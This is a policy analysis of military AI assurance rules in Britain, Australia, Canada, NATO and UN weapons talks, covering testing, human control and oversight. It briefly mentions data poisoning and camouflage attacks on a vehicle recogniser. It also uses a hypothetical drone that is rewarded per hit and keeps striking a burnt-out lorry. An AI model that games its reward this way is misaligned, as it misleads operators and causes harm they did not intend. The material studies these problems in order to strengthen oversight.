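Tests must cover the whole envelope, including its edges and realistic rare cases. The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour for inputs outside the envelope, which is more than the Pentagon's test manual requires on a literal reading. The Ministry of Defence admits that nobody can do this for every possible input, and another paragraph limits the duty to "reasonably expected inputs". For the recogniser, a sudden snowstorm should count, but a photograph unrelated to its task probably wouldn't.

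Like the Pentagon's manual, the directive requires separate data for training and for independent verification. The training pictures may also need to include a larger share of ambulances than the drone would encounter in war, so that the model learns to recognise them.

The directive sets no minimum accuracy. The team chooses performance targets and must show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure. The team can also argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to whatever it replaces. This overall comparison only works if somebody has measured how often the existing method is wrong, and it can hide serious errors. For example, human analysts might mislabel 20 vehicles in 1,000 while an AI system mislabels 15. The analysts' mistakes might be spread over every kind of vehicle, while all 15 of the AI's could be ambulances labelled as tanks.

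When a system learns a behaviour, the directive requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet "the intent" of the original requirement. This is particularly useful for learned systems because it could expose a poorly chosen reward. Engineers who rewarded a drone for every hit, for example, would have to explain why hits were a good measure of what the commander wanted, and might then realise that the drone would also be rewarded for hitting a lorry that was already burnt out. The directive gives no method for showing that the intent has been met, so a weak explanation could also be accepted.

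Safety work mostly follows existing procedures. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, MOD called its legal, safety and regulatory regimes "robust and effective" but was still assessing how AI might require them to change. JSP 936 keeps those regimes and extends them to cover AI. The team must look for hazards the AI introduces, such as faulty training data, and report them to the people responsible for the safety of the whole drone. It must also consider attacks on the AI, such as poisoned data or camouflage designed to mislead the recogniser, and tell the risk owner about any known weakness it can't fix.

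The Ministry of Defence expects AI to be too risky in some applications because it is difficult to assure, and in those cases "AI must not be adopted". The directive doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

### Evidence from suppliers

AI from a supplier must meet the same standard of confidence as AI the ministry builds itself. Teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence. A supplier that uses other companies' software must provide "compelling arguments" that this hasn't undermined confidence in the product. The directive also requires documents showing where all training and test data came from and whether its use was legal and ethical.

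A supplier could do this for a few thousand drone pictures, but it would be extremely difficult for a large language model trained on much of the public internet. Yet MOD's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff from the defence secretary and four senior colleagues, states an aim to make the most advanced models available "as soon as possible across all classifications". Teams that adopt those models will probably have to tailor the data requirement, and so accept less evidence for some of the ministry's most powerful software.

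The letter also promises to work with the US government on access to American models. Under the directive, the senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. When Britain shares or exports its own AI, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the recipient's use would comply with that policy. The weaker requirement is understandable because the ministry has far less control over what a foreign army does.

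Staff negotiating a contract should consider access to the supplier's data and algorithms as well as the finished model. Without that access, MOD might be unable to retrain the recogniser or find out why it failed. MOD found a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms and warned that some of its organisations may lack the maturity to be well-informed buyers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made buying faster but not necessarily better suited to AI, and recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works.

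The ministry has a template for model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and known weaknesses. The directive requires every model developed for real-world use to come with relevant information of this kind. A system card covers the complete product, including the sensors and the interface, and should be more useful to a buyer. For example, switching to a cheaper camera could ruin an image recogniser's performance even though the model and its card stayed the same.

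The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* for people who build, supply or use defence AI. The law firm Burges Salmon calls it an important indication of how the ministry expects them to design AI and provide evidence for it.

### In service and at retirement

When the drone passes from its developers to an operational organisation, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk. Staff must then monitor the recogniser's performance and check that it is still being used within its operating envelope. If the Army took the drone from southern England to Norway in January, this check should show that the recogniser was outside its envelope before it started making mistakes.

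After an update, tests must cover old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model that learns to recognise vehicles in snow may get worse at recognising them in sand. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert "should" check its output. Surprisingly, this check isn't compulsory for software that helps to choose targets.

The quality of monitoring depends on how much the ministry knows about what happened. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If nobody records that a strike killed an ambulance crew, the recogniser's performance figures can't include that mistake.

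JSP 936 requires documents and images produced with the help of AI to carry a statement saying so. The directive itself discloses that AI helped with its cover page and foreword. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 doesn't require a central record of AI use, so the lack of one isn't a breach, but without it the ministry would find it hard to know how often staff forget the label.

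The directive applies until a system's disposal but contains little about retirement. Plans should cover obsolete hardware, software and data, and the ministry's security rules apply to disposal. A model trained on secret pictures must be classified at least as highly as the pictures, so the Army couldn't simply sell the old drone with its software. The directive doesn't specifically require keeping a retired model, though investigators might need it to understand a strike from years earlier.

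### The aviation regulator's problem

*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It contains guidance and doesn't create new regulations.

Learned systems lose the traceability between requirements and code. In ordinary flight software, engineers might turn "stay above 150 metres" into a rule about altimeter readings and then into a few lines of code they can check. In a learned controller, no particular lines keep the aircraft above 150 metres, so the risk is hard to quantify.

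The Military Aviation Authority concludes that it can't yet prescribe how to solve these problems unless the design includes "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system so that a mistake by the AI does less harm. For example, a conventional program could monitor the learned controller and take over if the aircraft descended below 150 metres. Engineers know how to verify the conventional program, so the aircraft's safety would depend much less on the learned controller, which they can't fully verify.

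The regulator recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined envelope. A system that keeps adapting in flight would be much harder to certify if safety depended on it. An uncrewed aircraft with such a system might need a manual override, a kill switch or restrictions on where it flies. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should ask the regulator to agree to its plan for assuring the AI. For uncertified drones, the amount of scrutiny depends partly on the risk to other people's lives.

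The notice also warns that testing a system in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". JSP 936 relies more on testing, which it treats as critically important when nobody can explain a model's individual decisions. The regulator's caution seems better founded, because a team can test a learned controller for months and still miss the combination of wind, weight and sensor error that makes it dive.

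A safety monitor works well for altitude because an engineer can write down what a safe altitude is. Engineers use a learned recogniser to tell a tank from an ambulance because nobody can write an equally simple rule for that. The regulator's solution is therefore much better at preventing crashes than at preventing attacks on the wrong target, which the notice does not cover.

### What happens in practice

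*Laying the Groundwork* draws on annual statements from the ministry's organisations. The ministry lists 17 that have a senior officer for responsible AI, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Over half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported not yet using AI. The ministry says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage".

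A shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff was the most significant problem across all the statements. This shortage is serious for the directive because it repeatedly calls for "appropriate" checks and leaves staff to work out what is appropriate. In some organisations, technical experts support the senior officer on top of their main jobs. The ministry also admits that it has not finished turning its policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

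The report is much less informative about results. It doesn't give the number of AI systems the ministry has assessed, how many went to ministers, or whether anyone has halted a project. It states that local management of ethical risks is "appropriate", but gives no worked case that would let a reader judge. It also refers to "the report's recommendations", but the public version doesn't list them. Because the organisations are reporting on themselves, their admissions of difficulty deserve more weight than their praise.

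The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, whose members include critics from outside defence. By October 2025 it had met ten times and reviewed draft policies and real cases. MOD says the panel's job is to advise, scrutinise and challenge, and the report mentions no power to block a project.

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the same problem through the directive's text in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published in June 2026. In a structured interpretive review, they worked through the directive's requirements and grouped the difficulties of applying them. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that they found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that the directive is a foundation for governance but will work only with better methods,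 more guidance and more capable organisations.

Because this is an interpretation of the text, it can show where the requirements are hard to apply, but not how often real teams fail to meet them. Still, its conclusion fits what the ministry's own organisations reported about staff and guidance. The problem with evidence is also easy to see in JSP 936, which provides no scale of dependability and calls for confidence "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Two competent assessors could disagree about whether 300 successful trials of the recogniser were enough, and nothing in Part 1 would settle the question.

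### The part that the public can't read

Part 2 of JSP 936 is supposed to provide much of this detail. The cover note to Part 1, dated November 2024, said the ministry would develop Part 2 "over the course of 2024", although the year was nearly over. An undated page titled *JSP 936*, on the website of a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, calls Part 2 an ethical risk assessment toolkit and says the public can't currently see it.

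According to Part 1, the unpublished part was to contain the framework for assessing ethical risks and identifying novel or contentious uses, as well as more detail on what the senior officers do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the target-finding drone would need approval from ministers or only from the Army, or whether the rating method understates the risks of dangerous projects. The public version of Part 1 also replaces references to some internal policies, including the one on reporting ethical concerns, with a placeholder.

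Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a list of a weapon's weaknesses. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how the ministry distinguishes a moderate ethical risk from a major one. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The ministry could easily answer part of that criticism by publishing its rating criteria.

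### The push for speed in 2026

The June 2026 letter urges staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries and to "be bold". It announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, whose four areas of work include swarms of uncrewed systems. The letter doesn't mention JSP 936 or human control over weapons, though it calls for AI to be "applied responsibly and ethically". Developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI is the last of eleven actions under "People and Culture". The letter doesn't repeal JSP 936, but it may affect which duties a busy team takes most seriously.

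MOD also plans to explore, with Britain's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". This could help with the shortage of qualified assessors. Even after a fast general evaluation, the Army would still need to find out how the recogniser performs with its own camera, operators and weather.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that Britain's new government has since "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. The Ministry of Defence has promised a new strategic approach to military AI, with detailed plans for each area of defence. It also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. The November 2024 version is still the latest public text.

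## Australian and Canadian policy

Australian and Canadian policy, unlike Britain's, has to be pieced together from several documents, and some of the most detailed ones aren't rules. Australia has a short official policy, a paper it submitted to the United Nations, and a research report that is easy to mistake for policy. Canada has a defence strategy that promises a directive, and a federal directive on automated decisions that doesn't apply to its armed forces.

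### Australia's 2026 policy

The Australian Department of Defence published its newest AI policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), in March. It covers all AI that the department, the armed forces and the submarine agency use, from research to retirement, including generative models and software that recommends targets. Australia's government-wide AI policy originally exempted the defence portfolio, as InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported, so the department largely writes its own rules.

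The department must use AI lawfully, follow five principles that closely resemble Britain's, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. An "Accountable Officer" answers for an AI system at its current stage of life. For a drone with the vehicle recogniser, this could be the official who manages the purchase while the Australian Army is buying it, and someone else once it is in service. Before the handover, the first officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and tell the second officer about them. If testers had found that the recogniser does badly in heavy dust, for example, the second officer couldn't plausibly claim not to have known.

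The Accountable Officer also ensures that the system has an appropriate "control model", meaning how people and the system share control. The department's examples range from a human in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", and it sets no minimum level of human control for weapons. It calls human judgement central to the lawful use of AI, but its firmest commitment is that a person will always be accountable. As in Britain, a missile that nobody can recall after launch could comply if it passed its legal review and a named officer had accepted its risks.

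The policy lists "robust Test and Evaluation" among the controls but sets no passing score, number of trials or rule about separate test data. Its principle on explanation looks much stricter, because the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs "must be traceable". Taken literally, this would exclude most large machine-learning systems. The department presumably means something looser, such as logging inputs and outputs, but it doesn't define "traceable".

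The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that, after hearings in 2024, a parliamentary committee concluded that the department would need to develop ways of testing AI weapons before they entered service. There appears to be no public framework for this testing yet, though an internal or classified one may exist.

For AI in weapons, staff "must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity" on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary. The department told the committee that it reviews both new and "materially modified" weapons, and that it won't deploy any it can't use lawfully. The Australian Human Rights Commission objected to the lack of enforcement and added that states needn't disclose the results of reviews. The committee still decided that Article 36 was adequate. It also decided that the state would remain responsible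 for an unlawful attack if no individual could be held responsible, which may help to settle accountability but does little to prevent such attacks.

### The system of control

Australia gave a fuller account of how people control weapons in a working paper for UN talks in March 2019. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, which it had called "premature" in a statement published by the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. The paper was meant to show that militaries already control their weapons through a "system of control". Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, list its nine stages:

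1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses the example of a rifle to explain that pulling the trigger is only the last of many human decisions. Before a soldier fires the rifle, the government has decided to buy it, testers have checked that it works, lawyers have checked that it is lawful, instructors have taught the soldier to use it, and commanders have set limits on when to shoot.

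Nobody therefore has to control a weapon at the moment of attack. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, writes that a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if people had made the right choices about its design and deployment. The law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the result depends on the time, the place and the state of the battle. If a weapon can't make that assessment, its programmers or commanders could prevent it from attacking where the assessment is needed.

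The stages could work together. For example, testers might find that the vehicle recogniser mistakes ambulances for tanks in heavy dust. Lawyers could then approve it only for clear air, instructors could teach operators about the problem, commanders could forbid its use in dust storms, and investigators could check afterwards whether anyone had disobeyed.

But this works only if the testers try the system in dust. Five independent checks that each caught 80 per cent of faults would together miss only about 1 fault in 3,000. If four of them were based only on the first one's test report, the five together would miss 1 in 5. Nine stages therefore protect much less than they seem to if the later ones depend on the same evidence as the earlier ones.

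Sanders thinks the approach is useful but unfinished. Militaries already do most of what it describes, so they could adopt it without considering the special problems of autonomy. Because there are so many stages, the people at each one could also assume that someone else was responsible for legality. The 2026 policy partly solves this second problem by naming an Accountable Officer for each stage. It doesn't provide the standards that Sanders found missing, such as how reliably a weapon must recognise its targets or call off a strike when something other than the target comes within range of the blast.

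The 2019 paper is an official statement of how Australia controls weapons, but it was written for diplomats and contains no orders for anyone in the department. The 2026 policy doesn't cite the paper, though it also describes controls as "layers". The department told the parliamentary committee that its "system of controls" applies to AI and autonomous weapons, so the idea is still in use.

### The 2021 research report

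*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the defence department's science organisation published in 2021, contains some of the practical detail that the policy lacks. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with 104 people from 45 organisations. As Devitt and Copeland point out, it does not represent the views of the Australian government. (Devitt was also the lead author of the *Method*, and so is well placed to know.)

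The report offers three tools. Developers use a checklist to describe, among other things, which decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators. In a risk matrix, the team records each ethical risk, its planned response, who is responsible and the deadline. The third tool is a formal plan for dealing with legal and ethical problems, which the contractor writes for large projects with serious ethical risks. A team using the matrix for the recogniser would have to make someone responsible for the risk that it mistakes ambulances for tanks and set a deadline for dealing with it, which is more than the 2026 policy clearly requires.

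Companies can use these tools voluntarily, and Devitt and Copeland report that industry has adopted the framework. The department could also require them in a contract. But the 2026 policy doesn't list the *Method* among its related documents, so a supplier could ignore it without breaking the policy.

### Ninety seconds to approve a strike

An unofficial 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike on a target recommended by an ally's AI model with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander didn't build or review the model, can't fully audit it, and asks the legal officer whether they are operating to the ally's standard or their own.

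The author, who claims to have "been in the room", argues that Australia's 2026 policy provides principles, but its manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict don't yet explain how to apply them to an AI recommendation. In practice, Australian commanders follow whatever standard an ally has built into the tool, even though they answer to Australian law. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic also identify assurance standards and the division of responsibility as challenges when Australia develops AI with its allies.

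The author proposes that the department publish a table of procedures arranged by stage of targeting, speed of the operation and role of the AI. With the categories in the article, the table would have 45 cells, and the author doesn't fill in any of them. In the meantime, units could try five draft procedures. In the first, the "AI confidence call-and-response", the operator reads out four things:

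- the recommendation
- the confidence score
- which model produced it
- any warning about where its data came from

The commander must acknowledge each of the four items by name before approving the strike. If there is too little time, the commander signs a checklist of them instead.

This takes little effort and would probably prevent some mistakes. Naming the model is especially useful, because a commander with a list of tested versions could notice that the ally had updated the software. The confidence score is harder to use. A score of 0.94 can be taken to mean that about 6 in 100 such recommendations are wrong only if somebody has checked the model's scores against its results. The target in the article is one of seven on a list. If all seven had reliable scores of 0.94 and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would still be about 35 per cent. The commander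 can't learn any of this from hearing the number read aloud, and after a few weeks people could be reciting the whole exchange by rote.

The other four procedures are a flag for recommendations based on suspect data, a second person's approval for riskier strikes, a script for the legal officer, and a review after each strike that records which model was involved. The flag would change the paperwork for a strike but wouldn't stop it. The script includes the question "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" Each of the five procedures is binding only once a unit adopts it.

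The author also wants a rule for when an update to decision-support software requires another Article 36 review. The department has promised to review materially modified weapons, which may already cover some updates. However, it is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a material modification, or whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

### Canada's strategy

Canada published its first defence AI strategy in March 2024 (Department of National Defence, 2024). Under the strategy, uses of AI that involve lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", a more direct statement on human control than any in the US or British directives. The strategy also lists many things the department intends to do, but few have both an owner and a deadline.

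| Commitment | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Become "AI-enabled" | The department and the armed forces | 2030 |
| Set up an AI centre | None named | None |
| Write ethics principles and a risk framework | The AI centre | None |
| Develop standards, guardrails and checklists | The AI centre | None |
| Write an implementation plan with milestones | Digital Transformation Office | None |
| Issue a directive with responsibilities and timelines | None named | None |

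The only commitment with a date is also the vaguest, since almost any army with a chatbot could call itself AI-enabled.

The strategy promises tools for evaluating AI, starting with AI for military operations, but sets no test that a system must pass. It calls for a balance between testing and the agility to adopt AI quickly. One of its examples is a program that predicts breakdowns on navy ships. In early trials, the program predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time. It also raised false alarms, but the strategy doesn't give the number. Without it, the 75 per cent figure is weak evidence that the program works, because a program that predicted a breakdown every day would never miss one.

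The AI centre opened in the summer of 2024. The Department of National Defence's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) reported that the centre was still developing governance frameworks and guidance, and directed staff to its internal website for help. The document didn't mention the promised directive. Canada appears to have no public directive on autonomous weapons or on testing military AI, although classified or internal orders may well exist.

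Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 doesn't cover military matters, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026). One of its contributors, Balkan Devlen, wants the government to treat loss of control over advanced AI as a security risk with its own mandate and budget. Canada's 2024 defence strategy excluded AI that can match people at any cognitive task, citing disagreement among experts about whether anyone would ever build it.

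### The federal directive on automated decisions

Canada has a detailed directive on AI for its civil service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system's impact, and publish the results, before putting it into production. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Department of National Defence must comply but the Canadian Armed Forces need not, because they aren't legally a "department".

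Even at National Defence, the directive covers only administrative decisions, which the guide summarises as those that could affect somebody's "legal rights, privileges or interests". A program that ranks applicants for a civilian job at the department would therefore normally need a published assessment. The directive excludes the armed forces, so a program that ranks targets for the air force wouldn't need one, even though an air strike would affect people's rights and interests. The directive also excludes national security systems, though departments that use those systems for administrative decisions should follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

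The 2024 strategy says that some military uses may fall outside Treasury Board policy, and directs the heads of the defence organisation's main branches to jointly write guidance for those uses. It sets no deadline for this guidance either.

### The strongest sentence from each country

Canada's strongest sentence is the one on lethal force. The best candidate for Australia's strongest is the one that gives Accountable Officers the duty to "clearly document and accept" an AI system's risks, limitations and controls. The five questions for telling whether a sentence is binding have quite different answers for these two sentences.

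| Question | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The Accountable Officer | Nobody in particular |
| What act does it require? | Recording and accepting the risks, limitations and controls | Keeping a human in an undefined "loop" |
| Before which decision? | The handover to the next Accountable Officer | Not stated, but presumably each use of lethal force |
| Who verifies it? | Nobody named, though the defence AI centre is to develop ways to monitor compliance | Nobody named |
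| What follows if it isn't done, and who can waive it? | Not stated | Not stated |

The Australian sentence is closer to a binding requirement, because an auditor could check the document to see whether the officer had accepted the risks. But the policy sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an officer could comply by accepting a severe risk in writing.

The Canadian sentence is stricter and much harder to enforce. If the "loop" means that a person approves each target, the rule would forbid firing a ship's gun like the Phalanx in automatic mode, even against a salvo of missiles. If a person only has to turn the gun on, the rule forbids almost nothing. Because "always" rules out waivers, a navy that needed automatic mode would probably adopt the looser meaning without telling anyone. The directive Canada promised in 2024 could prevent this by defining the loop and naming someone to check that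 the definition is followed.

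## NATO principles and joint declarations

Britain, Canada and the United States also belong to NATO, a military alliance of 32 countries that has made its own promises about AI. It published its first AI strategy in October 2021 and a revised one in July 2024. NATO decides by consensus and can't order a member to test a weapon, so the effect of these promises depends on what each government does.

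In the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members commit to six principles for any AI they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human must clearly be responsible.
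- Explainability and traceability: AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, its members or both.
- Reliability: each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and undergo testing within them throughout its life.
- Governability: people must be able to notice unintended behaviour and act on it.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.

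Apart from lawfulness, NATO's six principles closely follow the Pentagon's five principles of 2020. None of the NATO principles requires a person to approve a target. The second requires human responsibility, but not specifically human judgment over the use of force, so, like the British and Australian texts, it could allow a missile that nobody can recall after launch.

The reliability principle suits narrow programs because their use cases are easy to define. A vehicle recogniser's might be "Label vehicles in daylight drone pictures", but a single large language model may both draft emails and summarise intelligence on targets. NATO's 2024 revision kept the six principles, recognised that the newest models are "multi-purpose" and called it vital to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The revision is compatible with the reliability principle if each use of a model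 counts as a separate application with its own tests, but that would be slow, and the revision doesn't specify whether members have to do it.

### Disengaging a system that misbehaves

The governability principle comes closest to requiring an off switch. AI applications must allow people to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when those systems "demonstrate unintended behaviour". They must also allow people to "detect and avoid unintended consequences".

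Grounding the remaining drones after a bad attack might satisfy this principle, as it might the Pentagon's "governable" principle, because "such as" makes deactivation only one example of a suitable step. The principle also requires only that people be able to act, and doesn't specify who must do so or how quickly.

The duty to detect problems is more useful for alignment failures. The drone that kept attacking a burnt-out lorry was misbehaving, but an operator who saw only a rising count of hits would have no reason to turn it off. To meaningfully satisfy the principle, the designers would have to show the operator what the drone was hitting.

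The firmest commitment in the 2021 strategy, which appears outside the six principles, is that NATO will carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. This specifies who must act, what they must do and when, but not who checks the assessment or what happens if the result is bad. The commitment also covers only NATO's own systems, while the members own nearly all of the alliance's weapons.

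### The certification standard

NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022, with one nominee from each member country, to turn the principles into something project teams could follow. One of its main tasks was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. The board began this work on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of the year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reported that a senior NATO official still expected the standard on time that November.

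The standard is hard to trace after that. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from NATO headquarters, lists the board's tasks in May 2024 but no finished standard. Under the revised strategy two months later, NATO still had to develop good practice in certification. NATO doesn't appear to have publicly announced since then that the standard is finished, although it may have issued it internally.

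In the board's founding text, NATO describes the standard as a "process standard", which means that even when finished it would check how a team works, not directly how well its product performs. A team that had documented its data, consulted its lawyers and recorded its test results could be certified even if its recogniser still mistook one ambulance in twenty for a tank. NATO may have chosen a process standard because it can apply to many kinds of AI, but a buyer would still need a separate minimum score for performance.

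NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once it exists. Until then, the people in charge of AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Member countries can use the board's tools if they wish. The board must make sure its work doesn't "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This concern is reasonable for a committee of 32 nominees, but the founding text contains no instruction to avoid certifying too easily.

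### Test centres, standards and purchases

The 2024 strategy lists "key elements" of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation among its desired outcomes. These are to draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for helping companies develop defence technology. The strategy also says that NATO needs a better understanding of which testers, laboratories and certifying bodies are available.

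NATO wants these centres to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the six principles. A laboratory could measure how often the recogniser fails in snow and check whether an operator can switch the system off. But it would struggle to test whether "clear human responsibility" exists in a particular army, because that depends on orders and people outside the laboratory.

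NATO often uses standardisation agreements to make its members' equipment work together. Countries agree to use the same specification for items such as ammunition or a data link. These agreements apply only to countries that accept them, and a country can record reservations. An agreement on test data or on the minimum contents of a test report would let Canada, for example, rely on Belgium's trials of a recogniser without repeating them all. Neither of NATO's AI strategies names such an agreement, though the 2024 version calls for "a growing range of standards" and assessment templates.

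In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System for its operational command. The AI software, made by the American company Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps commanders plan. NATO described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history, at six months from requirement to acquisition. NATO's own texts required a risk or impact assessment before deployment and periodic self-assessments afterwards. They don't require NATO to publish these assessments, so they give outsiders no way to find out whether the principles changed the contract, the tests or anything else about the purchase.

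### Measuring human control

NATO's researchers have done more than its policymakers to explain what human control consists of. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, builds on four years of work by a NATO research group. Boardman and McNeish work for the British defence ministry's laboratory, but the paper isn't British policy. It describes control as people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to get an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

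The research divides control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A tester could turn these into fairly concrete questions about an operator who checks the vehicle recogniser's labels before an attack.

| Dimension | What a tester could ask |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the operator reject a label, or only confirm it? |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | If the operator narrows the search area, does the drone stay inside it? |
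| Time | How many seconds does the operator have for each label? |
| Understanding of the situation | Does the operator know that there is a field hospital nearby? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the operator know that snow confuses the recogniser? |
| Ability to predict | How often can the operator guess the label for a new picture? |

Measuring a system on all six dimensions is more informative than asking whether there is a human in the loop. An operator with two seconds per label is in the loop but does badly on time and probably on understanding. Boardman and McNeish discuss this problem as "nominal human control", where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. The dimensions don't settle how much control is enough, and a system could score well on five and terribly on the sixth. But an army that measured all six would know how much control it was accepting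 on each.

Boardman and McNeish also accept that supervision during an attack is sometimes impossible, because an enemy jams the link, events move too fast or there are too many drones to watch. People must then exercise control beforehand, by limiting the area, time and permitted behaviour and setting conditions for aborting. The paper's measures include reassessing a system when it joins a larger network and watching for undesired behaviour that emerges from the combination.

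### The 2023 declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Japan, but not China or Russia.

The declaration's provisions on testing are close to those of the US weapons directive. The declaration calls for military AI to have well-defined uses and to undergo rigorous testing for those uses throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, states should check that critical safety features haven't degraded, for example by monitoring them. Safeguards should include ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Users should learn enough about a system's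 limits to avoid trusting it too readily.

Under the declaration, senior officials should also oversee uses of AI with serious consequences, including its use in weapons. Unlike the US directive, the declaration lets each state decide which officials do this and what they must verify, so one briefing a year to a minister might count as oversight. The declaration is not legally binding and has no provision for inspections or penalties. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped this.

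The declaration began at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The summits also produce their own statements. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed, but the United States and China did not. The statement was moderate, affirming human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and the importance of risk assessments, testing and training. Refusing to sign was a bigger change for the United States, which had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 statements, than for China, which had not endorsed the 2024 statement.

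### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Only the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could soon lead to a treaty. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The report defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The group's chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), arguing that the new wording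 could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program confirms it and a third component attacks, with the roles changing as the battle develops.

This matters for testing because parts of the network that aren't weapons could then need a legal review under Article 36. The vehicle recogniser might need one even if it only passed labels to another program. That would close a gap in rules that exempt anything that isn't a weapon, but thorough reviews would be difficult because reviewers can't test every combination of parts that might form during a battle. It is unclear whether the states intended to require these reviews.

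A draft under discussion in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had objected that an earlier version created duties to maintain such control but didn't clearly ban weapons that lacked it. A state that breaches a duty can promise to improve its procedures, whereas a ban would require it to give up the weapon. After the September session, Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

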